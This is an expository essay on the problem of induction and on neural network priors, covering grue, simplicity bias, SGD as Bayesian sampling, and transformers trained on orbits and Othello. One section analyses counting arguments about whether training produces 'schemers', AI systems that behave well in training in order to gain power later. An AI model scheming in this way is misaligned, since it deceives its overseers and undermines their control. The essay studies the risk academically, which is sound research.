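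Scorzato suggests a compromise based on measurement, in which a theory must list the quantities it assumes to be directly measurable, and two formulations are equivalent only if they predict the same measurements with the same precision. "Ξ = 0" usually fails this test, because nobody can measure Ξ in the normal way, as a value with a margin of error. This approach allows quantities that we know only through instruments, without requiring a list of fundamental properties. But somebody still has to judge which quantities we can plausibly measure directly, and a Martian might include grue.

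### A theorem about favouring hypotheses

Bradley privileges certain properties before any evidence comes in, and Avni privileges a relation between experiences. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves a theorem that helps to explain why they need to privilege something. It concerns a relation that holds when a body of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Titelbaum considers three conditions on this relation:

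- If the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, it doesn't also favour the other over the one.
- The relation is *substantive*: it holds in at least some cases where the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent.
- The relation treats all properties alike. If swapping predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the content of the evidence unchanged, then the evidence favours neither.

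He also assumes that we never run out of logically independent properties. For example, we could always add another digit of a stone's mass. The theorem is that no relation can satisfy all three conditions.

The proof works by changing the language. Suppose the evidence is that the first twenty emeralds are green, and the hypotheses are that the next one is green and that it is blue. (Other colours are possible too.) We can invent three predicates, X, Y and Z, and stipulate which of them are true in each case:

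| First twenty emeralds | Next emerald | True predicates |
|---|---|---|
| all green | green | Y and Z |
| all green | blue | X and Z |
| all green | another colour | X, Y and Z |
| not all green | green | Y only |
| not all green | blue | X only |
| not all green | another colour | X and Y, or Z only, or none |

The last row covers three combinations, which we can tell apart by some irrelevant detail, such as a digit of the stone's mass. In the new language, "the next emerald is green" becomes "Y and not X", and "the next emerald is blue" becomes "X and not Y". The evidence becomes "Z, and at least one of X and Y". Swapping X and Y exchanges the two hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. So under a relation that treated all properties alike, if the evidence favoured green over blue, it would also have to favour blue over green, which the first condition forbids.

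Titelbaum gives a recipe for constructing such a language from any logically independent evidence and hypotheses. The swap works only if each case in which just one hypothesis is true can be paired with a case in which just the other is true. If there are more cases of one kind than the other, he divides some cases more finely until the numbers match.

Anyone who rejects X and Y because they are at least as contrived as grue is already treating some properties as special, which is what Titelbaum says we have to do. His result also applies beyond formal theories, to any process that takes in evidence and two hypotheses and delivers a verdict, including an experienced scientist's judgement.

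It also means that nobody can learn the list of special properties from the evidence, because a reasoner would already need a list to find out which one the evidence favours. Bradley agrees, which is why he wants her to identify the fundamental properties from the description of a world. Titelbaum doubts that pure reasoning can do this. He points out that Aristotle's followers believed for centuries that lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it. That division is as disjunctive as grue, and it took Newton and others to discover that the same laws apply everywhere. Bradley could answer that the Aristotelians were wrong about which world they lived in, not about what is fundamental in each possible world. But he still hasn't explained how a reasoner could identify the right properties by reason alone, and Titelbaum says that nobody has offered a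 serious account of this.

Another response is that the true list determines which hypotheses the evidence favours, even though nobody can tell which those are. Titelbaum objects that this would let people justify theories too easily. An eighteenth-century chemist might have evidence that is neutral between the oxygen theory and the older phlogiston theory. Oxygen is a real kind, so on this view she is justified in projecting it. Without entering a laboratory, she could think of one experiment after another, predict each time that the oxygen theory would get the result right, and conclude from these predicted successes that the theory is true.

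Titelbaum himself thinks that what the evidence favours depends partly on the reasoner, for instance on her language or prior. Two people with the same evidence can then disagree without either being irrational, which is the result Bradley is trying to avoid. The theorem shows that Bradley can't get his constraint from the evidence or from a rule that treats all properties alike, but it doesn't show that he fails.

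Titelbaum regards as the best objection to the theorem that the languages in its proof can't express quantified claims or claims about properties themselves, such as that two colours are similar. He also represents evidence as just a set of possible worlds. Strasser's *What a Theory of Induction Could Be* (2026) proposes adding a little to this by modelling basic observations as sensor readings, which can be the same or different at different times in a physically meaningful way. Avni's matching experiences contain similar extra information. This may be a way around the theorem, but it makes one kind of sameness special. The Martian's ear is a sensor too, and it would respond the same way to a green emerald now and a blue one later.

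### Emeralds drawn at random

If something has to favour green, it might be our knowledge of how people sample emeralds. Neth showed that the grue prior for three emeralds isn't exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on the order of its colours. Suppose someone with this prior learns that a bag holds one green stone and two blue ones. She thinks green-blue-blue is three times as probable as either of the other orders, so she gives the green stone a 3/5 chance of coming out first. If she is drawing at random, the chance should be 1/3.

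In *Random Emeralds*, Neth derives exchangeability from the assumptions that sampling is random and that green is *observation-independent*. Green is observation-independent if learning which stones are green gives you no information about when you will observe them.

Exchangeability limits the prior probability of "green, then blue". With forty emeralds and a switch after the twentieth, this is one of about 138 billion ways to arrange twenty green stones and twenty blue ones. All of these arrangements must be equally probable, so each has a prior probability of at most 1 in 138 billion. "Green throughout" has no such limit, because forty green stones have only one colour sequence.

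The ceiling is much higher if only one more emerald remains. There are 21 ways to arrange twenty green stones and one blue one, so the sequence with the blue stone last can have a prior of up to 1/21. Exchangeability also doesn't guarantee "green throughout" any probability. Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of the 21 stones is blue and thinks each is equally likely to be the blue one. Her prior is exchangeable, yet after seeing twenty green stones she will be certain that the last is blue. So exchangeability counts heavily against a long run of blue starting right after the green stones, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect more green.

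A grue speaker can object that we should treat grue as the observation-independent property. Neth replies with an example in which you are about to draw two stones at random, and you think there is a 60% chance that both are blue and a 40% chance that both are green. If you learn that one particular stone is grue, you should be 60% confident that it will come out second, because a blue stone is grue only if it comes second. If you learn instead that the stone is green, you should be 50% confident that it will come out second, so only grue carries information about the order.

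This example assumes that the stones have their colours regardless of when anyone draws them. A grue reasoner could start instead with a 60% chance that both stones are bleen and a 40% chance that both are grue, regardless of the order. Learning that a stone is green would then make *her* 60% confident that it will come second. The assumption about colour, not random sampling, therefore rules out grue.

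Neth accepts that this position is consistent but thinks it comes close to believing in magic, since a stone's colour would have to be linked to when someone picks it. He also points out that a person can speak the grue language without believing this. This is a strong reply to anyone who knows how stones behave, but it helps less with choosing a prior before any evidence, when a reasoner has never seen a stone keep its colour. Neth says that assuming there is no such link may be "just how we roll", and leaves open what justifies the assumption.

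The emeralds people actually find are not a random sample. As Neth notes, if green emeralds were lighter than blue ones, they might lie nearer the surface and turn up earlier. Also, a reasoner with an exchangeable prior can't learn an alternating pattern, because she ignores the order of her observations.

To avoid this last problem, Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, suggests a prior that gives some probability to a stable chance and some to regular patterns, with less for more complex patterns. Such a prior allows learning from the order of observations, but it again depends on a measure of complexity. The probability it gives to "green, then blue" depends on whether the language has a command like `twentyzeros()`.

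### Choosing a language before science has found one

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, considers the choice of language the biggest philosophical problem for algorithmic priors. Ideally, we would use a language whose words match the real divisions in nature, but we don't know that language. Pruss argues that this is more than a practical difficulty, because one of the main purposes of inductive reasoning is to discover which concepts match those divisions. If rational priors had to reflect the divisions from the start, we would have to know much of what induction is meant to help us discover before we began.

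He illustrates the problem with Thomas Kuhn's distinction between ordinary and revolutionary science. In ordinary science, researchers share an established vocabulary and can use it to judge which hypotheses are simple. In a revolution, they replace that vocabulary. The new theory may be impossible to state in the old language, or so awkward that its length in that language can't be used to judge its plausibility. Much of the case for the new theory may be that the world is simpler to describe in the new language.

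Bradley has a partial answer. His reasoner still needs evidence to find out which world is actual, so there is plenty for science to discover. But scientific revolutions often concern worlds with different fundamental properties, and his method doesn't compare such worlds. His reasoner can't simply compare the length of a Newtonian description with that of a quantum one, because they are in different languages, and changing the language can alter a description's length by more than the two lengths differ.

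Pruss proposes that we use a language suited to human communication. This excludes, for example, a language in which only fairies have short descriptions, and it presumably makes green simple and grue complicated. He accepts that this choice is centred on humans and thinks human epistemology should be. He gives two reasons for expecting it to lead us to the truth. Being human may require some trust in human nature, and that trust is justified if a good God who loves the truth created us. Without the appeal to God, his position is close to Goodman's. Creatures whose nature suited them to speak of grue could trust their own nature in the same way, and after twenty green emeralds they would expect a blue one.

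## Networks with random weights: when training resembles Bayesian inference

Anyone whose prior favours short programs must first choose a programming language. Engineers who build a neural network don't make that choice explicitly, but the network's design still makes some patterns easier to express than others. Researchers can measure this bias before training by giving the network random weights and recording what it computes.

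### From weights to functions

A neural network is a calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. The simplest kind, a perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Larger networks have layers of such units, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Most units use a smoother rule instead of a 0-or-1 cutoff. Any setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, which assigns an output to every possible combination of inputs.

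Training usually starts from random weights. The training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, called the *loss*, and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This is *gradient descent*. In *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD, each step uses only a small random batch of the examples.

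Many different weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more weights than others. Take a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. Only six functions can result:

| Weights | Input combinations that give 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | none | 1/4 |
| Both positive | all except 0,0 | 1/4 |
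| First positive, second negative but smaller in size | 1,0 and 1,1 | 1/8 |
| First positive, second negative and larger in size | only 1,0 | 1/8 |
| Second positive, first negative but smaller in size | 0,1 and 1,1 | 1/8 |
| Second positive, first negative and larger in size | only 0,1 | 1/8 |

The prior probability of a function f, P(f), is the share of random weight draws that compute it. There are sixteen ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four input combinations, so a flat prior over functions would give each a probability of 1/16. With the perceptron, two functions have probability 1/4, four have probability 1/8 and the remaining ten have probability 0. Drawing the weights uniformly between −1 and 1 produces exactly the same probabilities, so a prior that is flat over weights can be far from flat over functions.

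Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a result about perceptrons of this type that holds whenever flipping the sign of any weight leaves its probability unchanged. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 input combinations. The combination of all zeros always gives 0, and every possible number of 1s among the other 127 outputs has the same probability, 1/128. The function "always 0" therefore has a prior of 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 under a flat prior over functions. A reasoner who puts equal weight on colour frequencies treats 127 emeralds the same way, although she also divides each frequency's probability evenly among the sequences that have it, which the perceptron need not do.

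### Seven yes-or-no inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tried random weights in a larger network, with seven inputs and two layers of 40 units between the inputs and the output. It can compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions of seven inputs. They drew weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. They then wrote each function's 128 outputs in a row and measured the row's complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a row by exploiting repeated patterns. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity. All the functions that came up often were simple. Extrapolating from the counts, they estimated that a function's probability, P(f), varies by 39 orders of magnitude. It made very little difference whether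 the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

That experiment doesn't show that the preference for simple functions makes trained networks predict well, because some other property of the networks might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, therefore tried to weaken the preference. They used networks with ten layers of units whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. In such networks, drawing the weights from a wide enough bell curve makes small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and makes complex functions more common. They compared a narrow spread of weights with one eight times as wide.

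They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until every answer was right, tested them on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, networks with the wide spread made many more errors than networks with the narrow spread. The narrow-spread networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the wide-spread networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both did poorly.

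Mingard and colleagues estimate that, even with the wide spread, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But complex functions far outnumber simple ones, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With the narrow spread, P(f) roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If P(f) fell slightly more slowly, like 2^(−0.9K) for complexity K, the total probability at each level would grow about 1,000 times larger with every extra 100 bits, and nearly all random networks would compute complex functions.

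The researchers also used the random draws to predict what training would find. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. A function that is wrong on 10% of input combinations, for example, has only about 1 chance in 850 of fitting 64 random examples (0.9 to the power of 64). The predictions matched the main trends in what trained networks found, for both spreads and for training sets of different sizes.

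A wider spread also led to more errors on new images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the gap in errors between the spreads narrowed. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence that the same explanation applies is the similar pattern of results.

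### Simple in terms of the inputs

None of these experiments shows that networks prefer green to grue. Suppose every stone is green or blue, and an engineer gives the two-input perceptron one number for whether a stone is green and another for whether someone observes it before the set time. "Green" is then the first input, which has a prior of 1/8 in the table. A stone is grue when the two inputs match, which no perceptron can compute, so grue has a prior of 0. If the engineer replaces the first input with the reading from a grue detector, grue gets 1/8 and green gets 0. Larger networks can compute both functions, but the same change of input still swaps the two priors exactly.

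This kind of prior favours functions that are simple in terms of the inputs the engineer chooses, so it is closer to Carnap's account, which ties priors to the reasoner's senses, than to Bradley's. Mingard and colleagues suggest that because networks succeed on so many scientific problems, their biases must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. But networks may succeed partly because scientists supply inputs in which their problems are already fairly simple. A network trained on encrypted versions of the same data would have almost no success, even though it would receive the same information.

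### How closely training matches the posterior

If a Bayesian started with P(f) and conditionalised on the training examples, her new probabilities would be the *posterior*. An engineer could sample from it by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit all the data, but that would take impossibly long. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks roughly evenly from the weights that fit. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training produces each function about as often as its posterior probability would predict.

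In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell even digits from odd, using the same 10,000 images but different random starting weights. After each run, they recorded the network's answers on the same 100 new images. They treated networks that gave the same 100 answers as computing the same function, which leaves about 10^30 possible functions that fit the training data. They estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that describes random networks exactly if their layers are infinitely wide and approximately if their layers are wide but finite.

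An average function had a probability of about 10^-30, but the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both the trained networks and the posterior. For each of these common functions, the probability under training and the probability in the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average, and samples from the posterior misclassified 1.61%.

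The agreement is impressive, but less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Both methods were right about 98% of the time, and the researchers found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one probability per image. To agree about hundreds of functions, the two methods mostly need to agree about which few images are hard.

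Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the size of the region of weights that produces each function. If one function's region is vastly larger than another's, training from a random start is more likely to reach it, regardless of the exact path. This explanation holds only if the regions differ enough in size. When the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less concentrated, the match largely broke down. Trained networks then had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for posterior samples. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'.

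Even with correct labels, training depends on settings that have no counterpart in conditionalisation. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the error rate rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the researchers increased the batch size from 32 images to 512. Quadrupling the step size then reduced it to 2.14%. With a different measure of loss, larger batches reduced errors. A mathematical model of an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps missed functions that together made up about a third of the probability under ordinary SGD.

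The order of the data can also affect what a network learns, whereas a Bayesian who conditionalises on two examples ends up with the same probabilities whichever comes first. Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to the value in the current example. The weight ends at 0.25 after a 1 and then a 0, but at 0.5 after a 0 and then a 1. Engineers usually shuffle the examples, which reduces such effects but may not eliminate them.

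These comparisons are least informative about the most widely used large models. In the Gaussian process, the features the network extracts from its inputs stay as random as they were at the start, whereas an ordinary network can learn new features during training. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that feature learning probably helps to explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and that much of the progress in large pretrained models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimiser introduces. Further training of a pretrained model also doesn't start from random weights, so P(f) is no longer the right prior to compare with.

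### Sampling from a posterior, or only seeming to

To say that training literally samples from a Bayesian posterior would be a strong claim, though some methods do so if they run for long enough. *MCMC* (2025) describes one that adds noise to each SGD step, so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at a single best point. Ordinary SGD is already noisy because it uses random batches. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), it would sample from the posterior if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, and had the right overall size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around near the best point, and how a careful choice of settings can make this approximate a posterior. But the noise in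 real networks is stronger in some directions than others. Engineers may also stop training long before the process settles down, as Mingard and colleagues did in most of their 2020 experiments.

Those experiments support the weaker claim that training behaves *as if* it sampled from a posterior. On some tasks and at some settings, many training runs produce each common function about as often as sampling from the posterior would. This is enough to make useful predictions, but we can't infer from it what will happen on a new task, and the experiment with randomised labels shows that the resemblance can fail.

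People also say that a network has a prior when they mean only that it has an inductive bias. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, measure inductive bias without needing to specify a prior. They train one network to label data so that a second network, the learner, can most easily predict the missing labels from about 30 examples, and they treat the resulting labellings as the ones the learner favours. Changing the learner's step size or starting weights changes its inductive bias, and they want their method to detect this. Almost any learner has a bias in this sense. A full prior would also determine how the learner responds to every possible body of evidence, and nobody can infer that from the bias alone.

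### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

In the experiments described so far, a function either fitted the training data or didn't. Language models never fit their data perfectly, because text isn't fully predictable, so it matters how a posterior trades accuracy against simplicity. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this trade-off for Bayesian inference in networks.

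The theory measures complexity by how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². To keep the loss below 0.0001, w must be within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1 of zero, so the range of acceptable weights is ten times as wide. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower λ means more of the nearby weights do almost as well, so the solution is simpler by this measure.

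Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use an approximation for the posterior probability of the region around a solution. For n examples, leaving out smaller terms and a constant that is the same for every solution, it is

−log(probability) ≈ n × (average loss) + λ × log n.

Suppose a simple solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than a more accurate one, but a λ 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the difference in loss counts 10 units against the simple solution and the difference in λ counts about 69 units in its favour, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable under the posterior. After 10,000 examples, the difference in loss counts 100 units against it and the difference in λ about 92 in its favour, so the accurate solution is about 2,700 times as probable. The two solutions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples.

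A learner can therefore favour a simple but slightly wrong answer for a long time, then switch as the data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple answer might be misaligned, meaning that it does something its developers didn't intend. They note that most results in the theory concern Bayesian inference, and that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. But they also report that researchers have found the theory a useful guide to how structure develops inside networks during training.

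### Counting the goals an AI system might have

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a counting argument about how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, while relatively few goals are ones developers want, so most of the goals that fit good behaviour in training would belong to schemers. Carlsmith thought the large number of such goals was a reason to take scheming seriously, though he didn't think probabilities should simply follow the count.

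Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks don't generalise. Almost all the functions that fit a training set give useless answers on new inputs, but trained networks usually do well. The experiments with seven inputs support this. A count that treats every function or goal as equally probable relies on a flat prior, and networks don't have a flat prior over functions even if their weights are drawn from a flat distribution.

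The number of functions of each type still matters, because the probability of getting a type is that number multiplied by the average probability of its functions. In the wide-spread networks, the simplest functions were enormously more probable than the average function, but complex functions were still more likely overall because there were so many of them. Someone who finds the counting argument plausible can therefore restate it in terms of weights, by asking what share of the weights that produce good behaviour in training produce schemers. Huemer's rule would also favour this version, since the weights explain the goals. Nobody has measured this share for anything like a current AI system. Schemers could be likely even if most goals didn't lead to scheming, because a few unwanted goals might occupy very large regions of weights. If most goals did lead to scheming, schemers could still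 be unlikely because they might need extra machinery to work out when to behave well.

Belrose and Pope are right that the count alone shows little about what training will produce. But the success of networks on ordinary tests doesn't show that schemers are improbable, because a schemer would also do well on those tests. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while working in essentially different ways, and so behave differently in new situations.

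### Whether universal induction explains generalisation

A preference for simple functions helps a network only if the data suit that preference. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether *Solomonoff induction* can explain the rest. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method in 1964. It is conditionalisation with an algorithmic prior over all possible programs. If some program predicts a sequence well, Solomonoff induction will do nearly as well in the long run, and the program's length limits the method's total extra loss.

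Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that any other explanation leaves the learner's bias unjustified. Like Bradley, they deny that past success could justify it, and they extend the point to evolution. Suppose each creature computes a function picked at random from all possible functions, and survives a day only if it answers that day's test correctly. Creatures that survive three days will do no better than chance on the fourth.

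They accept that a program is short only relative to a language, so they let programs use everything the predictor can already access, such as stored files, software and other programming languages. A program then counts as short if it needs little code beyond those resources. They prove that if another method does much better than this form of Solomonoff induction on some data, its code must contain information about the data that the predictor didn't have. No short program can create that information, so nobody can expect to invent a much better method without already having it.

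The theorem guarantees that no accessible rival would have done much better, though the predictions may still be inaccurate, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. The prior also depends on the predictor's history. If a community's libraries are full of books about grue emeralds, programs that mention grue will be short for its members. This adds a mathematical guarantee to something close to Goodman's view that past use makes a predicate projectible.

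Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that no method of prediction can be universal. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the digit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. A computer could produce this sequence, yet the predictor never learns to predict it. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem only because no computer can run it. Every usable method therefore succeeds on some patterns and fails on others.

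Sterkenburg also thinks it means little to say that a machine learning method approximates Solomonoff induction, because with a suitable choice of language, any method a computer can run counts as an approximation. He is partly responding to Mingard and colleagues, who suggested exploring links between their 2025 results and Solomonoff induction. He finds it interesting that the prior of some networks resembles a popular compression method, but he regards this as one bias among many and thinks researchers should work out which kinds of data it suits.

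Ebtekar and colleagues could make their claim testable by choosing a programming language in advance. Networks should then favour functions with short programs in, say, Python, even if those functions look complex by other measures. They cite a proof that wide networks devote disproportionately large regions of weight space to functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A narrow network is something like a short program, but they say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to all short programs. It doesn't in perceptrons, which cannot compute whether two inputs match, even though a program that checks this is very short.

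For now, the experiments fit Sterkenburg's more modest description. Mingard and colleagues explained why some networks generalised better than others by comparing one measured bias with particular targets, without needing a universal method. Ebtekar and colleagues would object that this leaves unexplained why real data so often suit the bias, but their own theorem doesn't explain that either, because it holds for any data.

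## Planetary orbits: whether accurate prediction leads a model to Newton's laws

Mass was one of Lewis's examples of a fundamental property, but astronomers could predict where a planet would be long before anyone knew its mass. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and this geometry was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. It says that the force between two bodies is

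F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers tides and falling stones, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also picks up something like Newton's law.

### Ten million solar systems

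They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times the sun's mass. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned each orbit into a sequence of symbols, like text. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbols from the earlier ones.

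On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Guessing that a planet stays put also works fairly well, because planets don't move far between observations. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's for the next position, and about 1,000 times smaller for the position 100 steps ahead.

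A predictor can be this accurate without calculating any forces. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two devices that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One extends smooth curves fitted to past records of the planet's longitude and latitude. The other calculates the positions of Earth and Mars on their orbits and converts them into a direction.

In the simple case of a planet circling its star at a steady speed, its next position is always a fixed number times its current position, minus its previous position, with positions measured from the star. For a planet that takes 12 steps to go round, the number is about 1.73. A network could work out this number from three earlier positions and then predict the orbit indefinitely, without representing a mass or a force. Newton's law explains why the number has that value, and predicts what the planet will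 do if something knocks it off course.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues therefore don't judge the network by its orbits. They give it small new tasks and look at how it extrapolates from a few examples, a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. The experimenter first specifies a *state*, meaning whatever she thinks the answers should depend on. For a planet and its star, the state consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates for the planet's position relative to the star, and two for its velocity. She then does the following:

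1. She makes up a small dataset in which every answer depends only on the state.
2. She *fine-tunes* a copy of the network on it, which means training it further from its existing weights.
3. She records the copy's predictions for new inputs.
4. She repeats this with many made-up datasets and checks whether inputs in similar states tend to get similar predictions.

No single prediction counts as right or wrong, because several extrapolations may be consistent with the state. The probe measures what a network favours after its main training, whereas Mingard and colleagues measured what networks favour when their weights are still random.

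The idea is easiest to see when there are only a few states and every answer is 0 or 1. One score measures how reliably the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and another measures how reliably it gives different answers to inputs in different states. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect first score but fails on the second.

Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which each answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers. They compared the fine-tuned transformers with an *oracle*, a simple model that received the six numbers directly. The transformers often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

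### A different law for each sample

A network that generalises in Newton's terms should be able to predict force easily. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, so the network needed only the planet's direction and distance from the sun.

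They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the predictions. They did this for five random samples, with m₁ as the planet's mass and m₂ as the star's:

| Sample | Formula for the transformer's predictions (up to a constant factor) |
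|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance. When an oracle made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples are different sets of predictions from the same fine-tuned network, and a search program will return some formula even if the numbers follow no simple law. So the table is good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws.

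Using m₁ is also a problem because the orbits contained hardly any information about it. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, just as heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes a similar limit in a simulation where a finger pushes an object. The way the object slows down while gliding reveals its drag, but its mass shows only when the finger pushes it.

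Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network the true force at two moments in each test system. Force times distance squared is constant along an orbit, so one known force is enough to calculate the force at any other distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Both bodies in these pairs move noticeably, so their masses can be worked out from their paths. The search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/e^r.

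### Othello boards and legal moves

The same researchers tested five types of network on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. The networks learned only from lists of moves, not from board positions. After training, their top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time.

The state here is the arrangement of tiles on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves did not make the network generalise more according to the board.

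The transformer seems to have generalised partly according to which moves were legal. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer scored only 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often had tiles of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right moves. The set of legal moves is a convenient feature because it is all a network needs to choose a legal move every time.

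Still, the networks had learned something useful about boards. When fine-tuned to predict which player had more tiles, the Othello transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without the earlier training.

In a simpler test, the networks tracked a marker that moved left or right along a line. They did well when the line had two or three positions, but their scores fell as the researchers added positions. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Some of the weakness may therefore be specific to transformers.

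### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit transformer had learned about force and that fine-tuning destroyed this knowledge. They repeated the experiment but replaced fine-tuning with a *linear probe*, which leaves the network unchanged. The experimenter records the outputs of one layer's units and looks for a weighted sum of them that matches the quantity of interest.

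On solar systems outside the training range, such a sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the network's computation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between predicted and true force was 0.05. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, both of which vary along an orbit.

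This may well explain the poor force predictions in our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues say they fine-tuned the model for that test on systems with many different star masses. The law that Internò and colleagues recovered isn't quite Newton's either. Their best formula adds a complicated sine term to 0.1/r², and one of their simpler candidates, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

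The two groups also measure different things. A linear probe finds information that a network contains, while the inductive bias probe shows what the network does with a few new examples. If brief fine-tuning erases the information about distance, the network had no robust tendency to rely on it. A Bayesian who favoured Newton's law wouldn't lose confidence in it after seeing a hundred forces that obey it.

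Internò and colleagues are right that fine-tuning can mislead, and it can do so in either direction. They tested networks on a simulated supernova that the networks predicted badly. A linear probe could barely recover the energy, with a correlation of 0.21. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the new task from scratch.

### Bins, noise and memory

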